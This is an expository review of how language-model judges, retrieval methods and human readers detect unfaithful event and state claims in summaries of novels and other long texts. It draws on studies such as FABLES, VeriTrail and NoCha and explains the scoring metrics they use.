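# Detecting unfaithful claims about events and states in long texts: language-model judges, retrieval and human readers

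## What is checked, who checks it and how the result is scored

An unfaithful claim is a statement about a text that the text contradicts or does not support. Large language models (LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) produce such claims when they summarise novels, reports and other long documents. A summary may say that two characters quarrel when they never meet, or that a reluctant heir is willing. A reader can spot such an error in a three-paragraph news item within a minute. In a 100,000-word novel, the evidence may lie in a single line or in the way a friendship cools over half the book, and few people will reread a novel to check a summary. Researchers have therefore tried checking claims with other language models, search programs and small models trained for the purpose, and they compare the results with human readers' judgements.

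The source is the long text used to check a claim. A claim is one checkable statement about the source, usually a piece of a summary worded so that a person can understand it on its own.

### Faithfulness and truth

A claim is faithful or unfaithful to its source regardless of whether it is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful.

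*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for labelling an answer against a reference text. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it fails only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is false. The rules usually agree. A correct answer with no added detail passes both, while a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added fails both. But a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails the faithfulness rule and passes the factual-correctness rule.

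A claim can also lack support without being contradicted. If a novel never mentions Marta's age, a summary that calls her "the forty-year-old Marta" does not contradict the novel, but the description is still unfaithful because readers will assume the age comes from the book.

LLMs have trouble applying this standard. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models to list the errors in summaries. The models tended not to flag details that were true in the world but absent from the source. They also reported omissions as errors, although they were instructed to check only what the summary contained. A summary can omit an event and still be faithful. The first problem matters most for famous books and well-known events, which a model already knows a lot about, and least for a novel that came out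 after its training.

The wording of the instructions also matters. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven LLMs as labellers of short answers, replacing a faithfulness criterion in the prompt with a factual-correctness one. For most combinations of labeller and answer-writing model, agreement with people who had labelled for correctness went up. When the task is to check summaries, a prompt that asks loosely whether a claim is "accurate" can lead the model to judge factual correctness instead of faithfulness to the source.

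### Events, states and how much of the book they need

An event claim states that something happened, and a state claim states how a person, a relationship or a thing is. In an invented novel where a mill burns down and Marta blames her brother Tomas for the fire, "Marta confronts Tomas after the fire" is an event claim and "Marta never forgave Tomas" is a state claim. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), readers checked book summaries, and event and state claims were the two most common types of unfaithful claim.

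Claims also differ in evidence scope, meaning how much of the source a checker needs to settle them. A checker can often settle a name or a date with very little of the source. If the summary puts the fire in 1911, one sentence in the book that gives the year is enough to confirm the claim or, if the year is 1912, to refute it.

One scene is enough to prove that the confrontation takes place. The novel is unlikely to contain a sentence saying that it doesn't, so a checker can be sure of that only after going through every place where the scene might have been.

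"She never forgave him" is hard to confirm and hard to refute. "Never" covers the whole of the book after the quarrel, so a bitter scene in chapter five no longer supports the claim if the two reconcile in chapter thirty. The reconciliation may not contain the word "forgive". Marta may turn up at her brother's door with a suitcase, and whether that amounts to forgiveness depends on what the reader knows about the two of them by then. The kind of claim is only a rough guide to its evidence scope, since some state claims are easy to check ("Tomas is left-handed") and some event claims take the whole plot to judge.

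### From a summary to a verdict

The usual way to check a long piece of writing is to break it into pieces and test each one, a method called decompose-then-verify. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes this method as typical but notes that its users seldom specify how each stage should work. For example, the summary sentence "After the fire she confronts her brother, whom she never forgives" could be split into two claims, that she confronts her brother after the fire and that she never forgives him.

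1. An LLM splits the sentence into claims: she confronts her brother after the fire; she never forgives him.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it stands alone: "Marta confronts her brother Tomas after the fire at the mill."
3. A search program, or the person running the check, supplies evidence from the source.
4. A verifier compares claim and evidence and returns a verdict, faithful or unfaithful.
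5. A rule combines the verdicts on all the claims into a verdict on the summary.

Programs can merge or reorder the early steps. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) first picks out the part of a sentence that anyone could check, then makes it self-contained using the two sentences on either side, and then cuts it into minimal claims.

Splitting a text into claims seems to work well, at least on factual prose. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that an LLM had extracted from 15 answers. All but one matched the answer they came from, and 397 made sense alone. But a text has no fixed number of claims. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites earlier work in which one method extracted about 20 claims from the average biography and another extracted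 about 33. A result such as "5% of the claims were unfaithful" therefore depends partly on how the text was split.

Gunjal and Durrett study the rewriting step, which can leave a claim with too little detail or too much. A bare claim about Ann Jansson may match a document about another woman of that name, so it needs a tag such as "the Swedish footballer". But if the claim also includes her birth date and club, the verifier has to confirm those too. If the evidence doesn't give the date, the claim fails even though its main point is right. In a controlled test, they found that an average of 6% of claims carried enough extra detail to risk hiding which part was wrong. In a novel, the needed tag is often a point in the story, such as before or after a fire, and a claim without it may be true of one chapter and false of another.

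Researchers disagree about whether splitting claims is worth the effort. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, worked with rumours from Twitter and news articles about them. Splitting a complicated rumour clearly helped when each part had its own passage of evidence. When the researchers repeated the evidence for the whole rumour under every part, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Wrong verdicts on the parts also carried over into the verdict on the whole, and did less damage when the verifier abstained in doubtful cases than when it guessed.

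Two other results seem to conflict. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checking models, reports that splitting changed GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points, on a scale where guessing gives 50, and lowered the best small model's score by 1.4. Bao and colleagues found that two tools that use GPT-4o to check summaries in separate sentences or claims beat GPT-4o judging whole summaries by six to ten points. The results probably differ because the *MiniCheck* tests started from single sentences, with two to four facts in each, while Bao and colleagues started from whole summaries. For the summary of a book, some splitting looks sensible, but very fine splitting may add cost and little accuracy.

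The verdicts on individual claims can be combined into a verdict on the whole summary. Under the strict rule, one unfaithful claim makes the summary unfaithful, so if a faithful claim scores 1 and an unfaithful one 0, the summary gets the lowest score among its claims. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people who label a whole summary at once are less strict. They had five LLMs label every sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared the human label for each summary with the minimum and the mean of the sentence labels. In two collections the human labels followed the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models, and in the other two for three of the five.

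Errors by the models could produce the same pattern, since one false alarm lowers the minimum to zero but hardly changes the mean. So an annotator checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful. The check was small and covered only sentences chosen as suspicious, but it shows that a detector that applies the strict rule correctly will lose points when scored against whole-summary labels.

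### Who does the checking

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to judge whether a claim or summary is faithful to the source. In whole-text checking, the prompt contains the entire source, so there is no search step that could miss evidence. However, the source must fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the user pays to process the whole source again for every claim unless the software can reuse its earlier processing.

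Retrieval-based checking gives the judge only the passages that a search step selects for the claim. This step often uses BM25, a formula that scores each passage by the words it shares with the claim. Words that are rare in the source count more, each repetition of a word adds less, and the score is adjusted for the length of the passage. Because BM25 compares words rather than meanings, the word "forgave" in a claim does not raise the score of a scene in which Marta leaves her brother's letters unopened, even if the scene fits the claim well.

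Retrieval also makes it hard to tell an unsupported claim from a failed search. If a judge receives five passages and none contains the confrontation that a claim describes, the confrontation may be absent from the book, or the search may have missed it. A judge that flags such claims raises false alarms, and one that accepts them misses invented scenes.

Entailment models, which are trained to decide whether a passage supports a statement, are smaller and cheaper than LLMs. The models in *MiniCheck* return a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as support. They do not distinguish contradiction from lack of support, which checking faithfulness does not require. The best of them has 770 million parameters and scored 74.7 on a set of human-labelled checking tasks, against 75.3 for GPT-4, at less than 1/400 of the cost.

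Given several documents, such a model tests the claim against each one and passes it if any single document supports it. In a long text, this works for the date of the fire but is close to useless for "never forgave", because the bitter chapter supports the claim and the later reconciliation does not count against it. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its test data did not require reasoning over widely separated evidence, so the near-tie with GPT-4 does not show how well the model would work on novels.

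Human readers supply the labels used to score every other checker, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier project had labelled consistent, using an LLM to suggest possible errors and a person to confirm them, and found errors in 128. Most of Bao and colleagues' eleven annotators specialised in this problem, yet their agreement in the first round, before they discussed their differences, was sometimes as low as zero. Both studies used short texts, and human labels on a 300-page book are unlikely to be more reliable unless the readers know the book well.

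### What the scores measure

Most studies summarize a verifier's verdicts in one or two numbers, and the same verifier can look excellent or poor depending on which numbers are used. In this section, "alarm" means a verdict of "unfaithful".

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are actually unfaithful. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that are flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either of them is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful items that the judge passes and the share of unfaithful items that it catches. A judge that guesses at random or passes everything scores 50%.

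Pair accuracy scores a judge on minimal pairs, each made up of a true and a false claim about the same event or entity that differ only in the false detail. An example is "Marta confronts Tomas after the fire" and "Marta confronts Tomas before the fire". NoCha, a test on recent novels, consists of such pairs. The judge earns a point only if it labels both claims correctly, so random guessing scores about 25% and a judge that labels every claim true scores zero.

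Pair accuracy therefore tends to be lower than balanced accuracy for the same judge. A judge that is right on 83% of true claims and 83% of false ones has a balanced accuracy of 83%. If its errors are independent, its pair accuracy is 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%. Otherwise it can be anywhere from 66% to 83%, depending on how often the judge gets both claims in a pair wrong.

The share of a judge's flags that are correct depends on prevalence, the share of claims that are in fact unfaithful. If that judge checks 1,000 claims from real summaries, it catches 83% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 17% of the faithful ones. At 10% prevalence, it catches 83 of 100 unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 153 of 900 faithful ones, so 83 of its 236 flags are correct, about 35%. At 2% prevalence, it catches about 17 of 20 unfaithful claims and wrongly flags about 167 of 980 faithful ones, so only 9% of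 its flags are correct.

| Prevalence | Unfaithful claims | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 415 | 85 | 83% | 0.83 | 83% |
| 10% | 100 | 83 | 153 | 35% | 0.49 | 83% |
| 2% | 20 | about 17 | about 167 | 9% | 0.16 | 83% |

The judge is the same in every row. In general, with the false-alarm rate as the share of faithful claims that the judge flags,

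precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate).

When errors are rare, the result of this formula depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. At 2% prevalence, the judge would have to pass 98.3% of faithful claims, instead of 83%, for half of its alarms to be correct. The share of passed claims that are unfaithful, meanwhile, falls from about 2.2% at 10% prevalence to 0.4% at 2%. Overlooking these effects of prevalence is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980.

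Real checkers also have low precision when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers, a different task from checking summaries. At a prevalence of 2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision among the independent tools, about 16%. It flagged only 5% of genuine references but missed more than half of the invented ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the invented references but also flagged 70% of the genuine ones, so at the same prevalence fewer than three in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

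Precision can be higher where errors are more common or the checker is more careful. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 44.7% to 50.6% of flagged claims were true errors. Some of the other flags came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline rather than from mistakes by the checker.

F1 also depends on which class counts as the target. In the 10% row, the judge's F1 is 0.49 for finding unfaithful claims but 0.90 for finding faithful ones. A judge that labels every claim faithful would score 0.95 on the latter measure, so a high F1 for the faithful class is no evidence that a judge can detect errors.

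In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for similar reasons that judges should be chosen by balanced accuracy. They compare two judges on 1,000 items, 8.3% of which violate a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the harmless items, while Judge B catches 57% and passes 92%. B scores higher on plain accuracy and F1, but Collot and colleagues prefer A, which has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

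They are right for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave, but it is less clear that they are right for an editor who has to follow up every alarm. Judge A raises 196 alarms and finds 63 violations, while B raises 116 and finds 47, so an editor using A would check 80 more alarms to find 16 more violations. That is worth the extra work if a missed error is a disaster, but probably not if it is a slip about a minor character's job.

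It is also a mistake to treat a judge's alarm rate as the summariser's rate of unfaithful claims. The judge in the table flags 23.6% of claims when 10% are unfaithful and 18.3% when 2% are, so a fivefold difference between two summarisers appears as a ratio of about 1.3. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's two error rates on a sample with human labels and correcting for them. The correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the alarm rate and divides the result by recall minus the false-alarm rate: (23.6 − 17) / (83 − 17) = 10%. If the human-labelled sample is small, both error rates are uncertain, and when few claims are unfaithful, a slight error in the false-alarm rate can shift the estimate by more than the true rate.

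### From one claim to twenty

These figures are all for single claims. Under the strict rule, a summary passes only if every claim in it passes, so errors build up. Suppose a better judge passes 95% of faithful claims and its errors are independent. Its chance of passing a summary of 20 faithful claims is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it would wrongly fail nearly two thirds of such summaries. To pass 95% of them, it would have to pass 99.7% of faithful claims.

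Independence is a strong assumption. A judge that has misread the relationship between Marta and Tomas will probably misjudge every claim that involves it, so its false alarms will be concentrated in a few summaries and more of the others will pass. With the same 95% per claim, the share of faithful summaries that pass could in principle be as high as 95%, or as low as zero if each summary drew exactly one false alarm. Finding where a given judge falls in that range requires testing it on whole summaries.

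Prevalence also depends on the unit being checked, so errors in the same texts can be rare among claims but common among summaries. If 2% of claims are unfaithful and the errors fall at random, a third of 20-claim summaries contain at least one. At 10%, the share rises to 88%.

Scores for whole summaries can also overstate how well a judge detects errors. Suppose the judge that passes 95% of faithful claims catches 60% of unfaithful ones, and each summary contains 19 faithful claims and one unfaithful one. The judge will flag about 85% of the summaries. But in about 25% of all the summaries, it will miss the real error and flag a faithful claim instead. A test that looks only at the label for the whole summary counts each of those as a success.

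## Book summaries checked by people who had read the books: FABLES

Paying someone to read a novel just to check its summaries is expensive because a novel takes many hours to read, so Kim and colleagues looked for people who had already read recent books for pleasure. They hired 14 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, bought electronic copies of 26 books that these readers listed, and had five language models summarise each one. The readers then judged the summaries claim by claim. The resulting collection, FABLES, shows the kinds of errors that models make about whole books. Kim and colleagues also used part of it to test LLM judges.

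### Twenty-six books and 3,158 claims

The books average about 121,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model divides text into), and the longest has 244,000. Most are romances, fantasies, mysteries or thrillers, and one is a work of history. Kim and colleagues wanted books from 2023 or 2024 because these were unlikely to be in the models' training data, but their list includes *Sorrow and Bliss* from 2020 and *Flawless* from 2022.

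The summarisers were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus, in the versions available in February 2024. Each model summarised a book in chunks and then merged neighbouring summaries in pairs until one was left. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral used chunks of 2,048 tokens, or about sixty chunks for an average book. GPT-4 Turbo used chunks of 100,000 tokens, and Claude 3 Opus used chunks of 180,000, large enough to hold nearly all of the books whole. The merging step uses only the summaries, not the book's text, so a model can join two scenes wrongly even when both summaries are right.

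GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Kim and colleagues traced every claim in a random sample of 100 back to its summary. They also checked 20 summaries for omissions and found that GPT-4 had dropped 3.8% of the sentences, mostly generic remarks about intrigue and danger.

The readers gave each claim one of four labels: faithful, unfaithful, partial support or can't verify. They could search the full text, and they added reasons and quotations where they had them. Readers spent about 11 hours on each book and were paid $200 per book, so the labels cost $5,200 in all, or $1.65 per claim. That is cheap for this kind of work because the readers had already read the books and were not paid for that time.

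The readers judged about 77% of the claims faithful, 13% partly supported and 8% unfaithful, and could not verify the other 2%. The unfaithful share ranged from 2.1% for Claude 3 Opus to more than 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral. Only four of the 130 summaries consisted entirely of faithful claims. A test on whole summaries under the strict rule, by which one bad claim fails a summary, would therefore have had almost no faithful examples.

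For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second person who had read them. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what would be expected if each reader assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. Chance agreement here is about 77%, because both readers called most claims faithful. Kappa is therefore (91.3 − 77) / (100 − 77), or 0.62.

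Agreement of 91.3% is respectable on a hard task, but it leaves ten of the 115 claims disputed. At the overall rate, only about nine of the 115 would be unfaithful, so if even a few of the disputes were over those, the unfaithful labels would be much less reliable than 91.3% suggests. Individual readers were consistent, though. In five of the books, 46 claims in the first summary that a reader checked had an equivalent in the last, and the reader gave both the same label every time.

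### What the readers objected to

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by what they were about and by the reasoning needed to reject them, leaving out 42 whose problem was unclear. A claim could get more than one label, so the percentages are shares of the labels.

| What the claim was about | Share | Reasoning needed to reject it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character, relationship or thing | 38.6% | Indirect | 50.2% |
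| Event | 31.5% | Direct | 36.8% |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | Subjective judgement | 7.2% |
| The narrative as a whole | 11.2% | Information from outside the story | 5.7% |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | | |

One of the state claims, from Mixtral's summary of the fantasy romance *Divine Rivals*, is that Roman Kitt, a young journalist, is under pressure from his father to join the family business. The reader rejected it because the father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. A checker therefore has to find the bribes, work out that they benefit Roman and see that they don't fit the claim. Claude 3 Opus's summary of the same novel mentions an engagement that the father arranged for Roman. If that is right, the father does press his son, but about marriage, and a checker that looks for signs of a domineering father could easily pass the claim.

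An event claim about *Yellowface* has a different kind of error. The summary says that Patricia Liu discovers that June has sold a manuscript by Patricia's daughter Athena, and confronts June. The reader objected that Patricia never confronts June. The people in the claim are all characters in the novel, and its plot might plausibly lead to such a scene.

Other claims can be checked against a single passage. In one summary of a spy novel, the heroine, Maggie, has a "brief affair" with a doctor named Danny, but the book states directly that they are married. Such direct evidence was enough for 46.5% of the event claims and 39.4% of the state claims, but only 16.7% of the claims about the narrative as a whole.

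The 50.2% figure for indirect reasoning covers two kinds of cases. Kim and colleagues used that label both when a reader had to combine several pieces of evidence and when the reader argued that the book gave no support for the claim. For a machine, connecting two scenes is a different task from establishing that a scene is missing.

In a few cases the readers relied on knowledge from outside the book. The sample entry that Kim and colleagues published with their data contains the claim that *Wildfire* is the first book in the Icebreaker series. The reader marked it unfaithful, gave no quotation and explained that the novel is the second in the series, which the book does not mention. The label is still correct under the faithfulness rule.

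### Judges on seven of the books

To test LLM judges, Kim and colleagues chose seven books of under 125,000 tokens, each with at least one unfaithful claim. These gave 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. They gave the judges a short prompt containing some text and a claim, and asked whether the claim was true or false based on the text.

GPT-4 Turbo judged every claim under four conditions: with no text, with five passages BM25 selected, with the quotations the readers had supplied, and with the whole book. Claude 3 Opus judged them only with the whole book. In the table below, the catch and false-alarm rates for the first three conditions are unweighted averages of the paper's figures for each book, so they are approximate. The rates for whole-book judging come from the paper's counts of individual verdicts.

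| Judge and evidence | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims flagged | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no text | 75% | 81% | 0.167 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, BM25 passages | 57% | 33% | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, readers' quotations | 83% | 48% | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 41% | 7% | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 59% | 5% | 0.582 |
| Flagging every claim | 100% | 100% | 0.174 |

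The last row provides a useful baseline. A program that flags every claim has a recall of 100% and a precision of 69/723, or 9.5%, which gives an F1 of 0.174. GPT-4 Turbo without any text scored slightly lower. This is reassuring in one way, because a judge that had memorized the novels during training would have done better. Even for *Sorrow and Bliss*, which had been out for more than three years, it labeled only about 20% of the faithful claims as faithful.

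Given the whole book, Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and raised 31 false alarms, so 57% of its flags were correct. GPT-4 Turbo caught 28 and raised 48 false alarms, so 37% of its flags were correct. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 87.7%, lower than the 90.5% it would have scored by calling every claim faithful. Both judges had an F1 above 0.93 on the faithful claims, which would look excellent if reported alone.

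Kim and colleagues concluded that even Claude 3 Opus performed too poorly to be a reliable judge. That seems right for the models of early 2024, because the best of them missed about two in five unfaithful claims. The size of Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 Turbo is less certain, because its catch rate of 59% is based on only 69 unfaithful claims. The 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and more if errors from the same book tend to be caught or missed together.

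Judging the 723 claims against the full text of the books cost about $1,070 with Claude 3 Opus and $720 with GPT-4 Turbo. That is about $1.48 and $1.00 per claim, close to what a human reader cost.

The test also left out claims readers had marked as partly supported or impossible to verify, because those labels are more subjective. The seven books had 126 partly supported claims, nearly twice as many as the unfaithful ones. A person checking a real summary can't skip such claims, and a claim with one wrong detail among several right ones is probably harder to catch than one that is wrong throughout. The same judges would therefore most likely score lower on complete summaries than the published results suggest.

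### Events that never happened and the limits of search

Five passages of at most 256 tokens make up about 1% of an average book in the collection. That can be enough to check the claim that Maggie had only a brief affair with Danny, if the right passages are retrieved. But no passage contains Patricia's confrontation with June. BM25 will still return five passages, because it ranks whatever the book contains. They will probably be scenes that mention Patricia, June, Athena or the manuscript, so they will look relevant.

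The passages don't contain the information needed to distinguish such an invented scene from a real one that the search missed, so rewording the prompt can't help the judge do it. A prompt can only set a strict policy of flagging every claim the passages don't support, or a lenient one of flagging only claims they contradict.

Suppose a judge follows the strict policy, flagging every claim for which the search finds no support, and never misreads a passage. It catches every invented event, and its false-alarm rate is the share of faithful claims for which the search fails. With 69 unfaithful claims and 654 faithful ones, the search must succeed for about 89% of the faithful claims for at least half of the judge's flags to be correct.

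With BM25, GPT-4 Turbo seems to have leaned towards the strict policy. It flagged a third of the faithful claims and caught 57% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 41% when it had the whole book. Kim and colleagues write that retrieval "completely fails" in their setting, which is fair as a judgement of its usefulness but can mislead about the cause. The judge caught most of the errors, but it also raised roughly five false alarms for each one it caught.

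Longer passages helped, as one would expect if missing context was the problem, but BM25 still did worse than giving the judge the whole book. One could instead search by character rather than by claim and collect every scene in which Patricia appears. A minor character's scenes may fill only a few dozen pages, and a judge that read them all could say with some confidence that no confrontation occurs, but the scenes of two main characters would make up most of the novel. How badly retrieval does should therefore depend on a claim's evidence scope, which can be examined using NoCha, a test of paired claims.

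### Why the readers' own quotations fell short

When the judge was given quotations that readers of the book had used to justify their labels, it caught 83% of the unfaithful claims, the best rate of any judge that saw text from the book. But it also flagged nearly half of the faithful ones. Compared with BM25, its F1 was only 0.01 higher on unfaithful claims and was lower on faithful claims, at 0.675 against 0.779.

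The quotations were short, averaging 244 tokens across the whole collection for claims that GPT-4 Turbo passed and 149 for those it flagged, while the BM25 passages averaged more than 1,100 in both cases. They were also hard to understand out of context. The claims refer to characters by name, but a quoted line is more likely to use "he" or "she", and a judge without the surrounding page can't tell who is meant. When Kim and colleagues compared readers' reasons for rejecting claims with the evidence supplied, the quotations covered every part of the reason in only a little over half of the cases, often because the reader had found nothing to quote.

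Readers had the most trouble with claims about a book as a whole. One said she or he knew at once whether a statement about a theme was true but struggled to find a line that proved it. Another remarked that for claims about style and intent, an accurate citation would be the whole book. The readers based their labels on having read the novel, and their quotations record only part of what they used. Nobody had asked them to gather enough evidence to convince someone who hadn't read the book, so the low score does not prove that human evidence is worse than a search program's.

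By the approximate rates above, GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy is about 68% with the quotations and 67% with the whole book. Its F1 is much higher with the whole book, because faithful claims outnumber unfaithful ones by more than nine to one, so false alarms lower F1 a lot. The model flagged more claims as unfaithful when given the quotations, and which input is preferable depends on how much time there is to check the flagged claims.

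### Errors with the whole book in view

A judge given the whole text needs no retrieval step, but it can still miss the evidence. Claude 3 Opus missed 28 unfaithful claims, and Kim and colleagues found that 75% of these needed indirect reasoning, compared with 62.8% of all unfaithful claims in the seven books. They take this as a sign that judges struggle to combine evidence from different places. This explanation is plausible, but the difference amounts to three or four claims.

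In a manual analysis of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes, 23.1% involved information outside the narrative, 20.5% involved assessments based on common sense and 12.8% involved mixed-up characters. Common sense is an unreliable guide to what happens in fiction. A mother who learns that someone has sold her dead daughter's manuscript would normally confront the thief, and a father with a family business often wants his son to join it. Summarising models may well invent such details because they are likely, and a judge that relies on likelihood will accept them for the same reason.

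If so, different models should tend to miss the same claims, and they did. GPT-4 Turbo missed at least 24 of the 28 unfaithful claims that Claude 3 Opus missed. If their misses had been independent, the overlap would have been about 17. Flagging every claim that either model labeled unfaithful would have caught at most 45 of the 69 unfaithful claims, four more than Claude 3 Opus caught alone, and would have added GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms.

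GPT-4 Turbo also judged its own summaries leniently, catching 3 of the 17 unfaithful claims in them, compared with 25 of the 52 in summaries by other models. Claude 3 Opus caught 9 of the same 17, so the errors were not unusually hard to detect. Seventeen claims is a small sample, and Kim and colleagues warn against reading much into scores for single summarisers, but it seems unwise to use a model as the only judge of its own work.

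Claude 3 Opus's own summaries illustrate the effect of unfaithful claims being rare, since only one of their 141 claims in the test was unfaithful. When Claude 3 Opus judged these claims, it wrongly flagged seven faithful ones and missed the unfaithful one.

### A re-test on 22 of the books

In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) reused this material with other judges. They had the texts of 22 of the books and most of the pipeline that produced the original summaries. They generated new summaries with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, this time saving every intermediate summary. The new summaries yielded 734 claims. Nearly half repeated something the original readers had accepted, so these counted as faithful. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled the rest themselves.

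About 14% of the claims were unfaithful, under a broader definition than in the original test. A claim was unfaithful unless the book strongly implied every part of it, so partly supported claims now counted as errors. Because the definition changed and the claims are new, the scores can't be compared directly with those from 2024.

| Judge and evidence | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
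|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole book | 17.7% | 1.3% | 68.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole book | 31.2% | 9.7% | 33.7% | 60.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, chunks of 32,000 tokens | 60.4% | 22.3% | 29.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o, 15 retrieved chunks | 69.8% | 16.7% | 39.6% | 76.5% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, early stopping | 86.5% | 17.2% | 44.1% | 84.6% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, no early stopping | 70.8% | 3.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% |

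Here retrieval beat whole-text checking by a wide margin, the reverse of the 2024 result. Even Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for entailment, did better than the two LLMs given the entire novel.

The amount of text explains part of the reversal. Each retrieved chunk held up to 2,048 tokens, so fifteen of them covered about a quarter of an average book instead of 1%. The search also compared numerical representations of meaning rather than shared words, so it could potentially find scenes that a claim describes in different words. But the judges also differed, since GPT-4o was given the retrieved chunks, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small GPT-4.1 Mini were given the whole book. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of retrieval, and a stronger model with the whole book might have scored higher.

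The prompt also affected the results. On six of the books, Metropolitansky and Larson replaced their own detailed instructions with the short true-or-false question from the 2024 test. The share of unfaithful claims caught fell from 81% to 56% for VeriTrail and from 61% to 45% for GPT-4o with five retrieved chunks. It rose slightly, from 22% to 28%, for GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book. The original retrieval scores might therefore have been better with a stricter prompt, but these results don't suggest that the short question held back the judges that had the whole book.

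VeriTrail, the method that did best, works backwards through the stages that produced a summary. One example is the claim that a character named Charlie Brown is eager to reunite with her husband Harry.

1. An LLM reads the intermediate summaries that fed into the final one, 40 sentences at a time, and picks out those that bear on the claim.
2. It gives a provisional verdict on the basis of what it has picked.
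3. If the verdict is favourable, it moves back to the material behind the chosen sentences. If not, it moves back to the material behind everything it has just read, in case it overlooked something.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the book itself. With early stopping, it gives up at the first unfavourable verdict.

In VeriTrail's selection step, a language model reads every candidate sentence, whereas a search program only scores passages for similarity. When Metropolitansky and Larson replaced this step with a similarity search, again on six books, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes fell from 69.2 to 61.5, below the 66.6 of ordinary retrieval. They attribute VeriTrail's lead on novels more to the model's reading of every candidate sentence than to the tracing.

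More careful reading did not remove the difficulties found in the 2024 test. VeriTrail passed the claim about Charlie Brown because the model inferred a marriage from evidence that she was looking forward to seeing Harry. It also wrongly flagged a claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women, because the links between them are subtle and far apart in the book.

The method also gives some idea of where errors come from. Among the unfaithful claims that it correctly flagged and could trace, it attributed about 20% to the summaries of single chunks, 47% to the intermediate merging and 32% to the final merge. This suggests that most false statements in these summaries arose during merging, when the model was working from earlier summaries rather than the text of the book.

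Without early stopping, VeriTrail cost $1.20 per claim with GPT-4o, ten times as much as ordinary retrieval with fifteen chunks. With the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and early stopping, it cost 9 cents and still beat the competing methods. All versions need the intermediate summaries, so someone who has only the finished summary and the novel can't use the method as it stands.

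## True and false claims about the same event in a novel: NoCha

The seven-book test in FABLES contained only 69 unfaithful claims, because it relied on errors that models happened to make. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, asked readers of novels to write false claims on purpose, each with a true counterpart. Their test, NoCha, has 1,001 of these minimal pairs, so its scores for catching errors are based on 1,001 false claims.

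### Readers as authors of the errors

Sixty-three of the 67 books came out in 2023 or 2024. The other four are classics, such as *Little Women*, that are out of copyright, so the pairs about them serve as a public sample. The books average 127,000 tokens and range from 49,000 to 336,000.

Twenty-three readers, 18 of them hired through Upwork, worked on the pairs, which paid $3 to $5 each. They started with a true claim about an event or a character and changed it into a false one about the same point. They were told to make the second claim indisputably false but partly true, and not to simply swap one name for another. In about 30% of the pairs, a model had written one of the two claims, and some of these came from FABLES.

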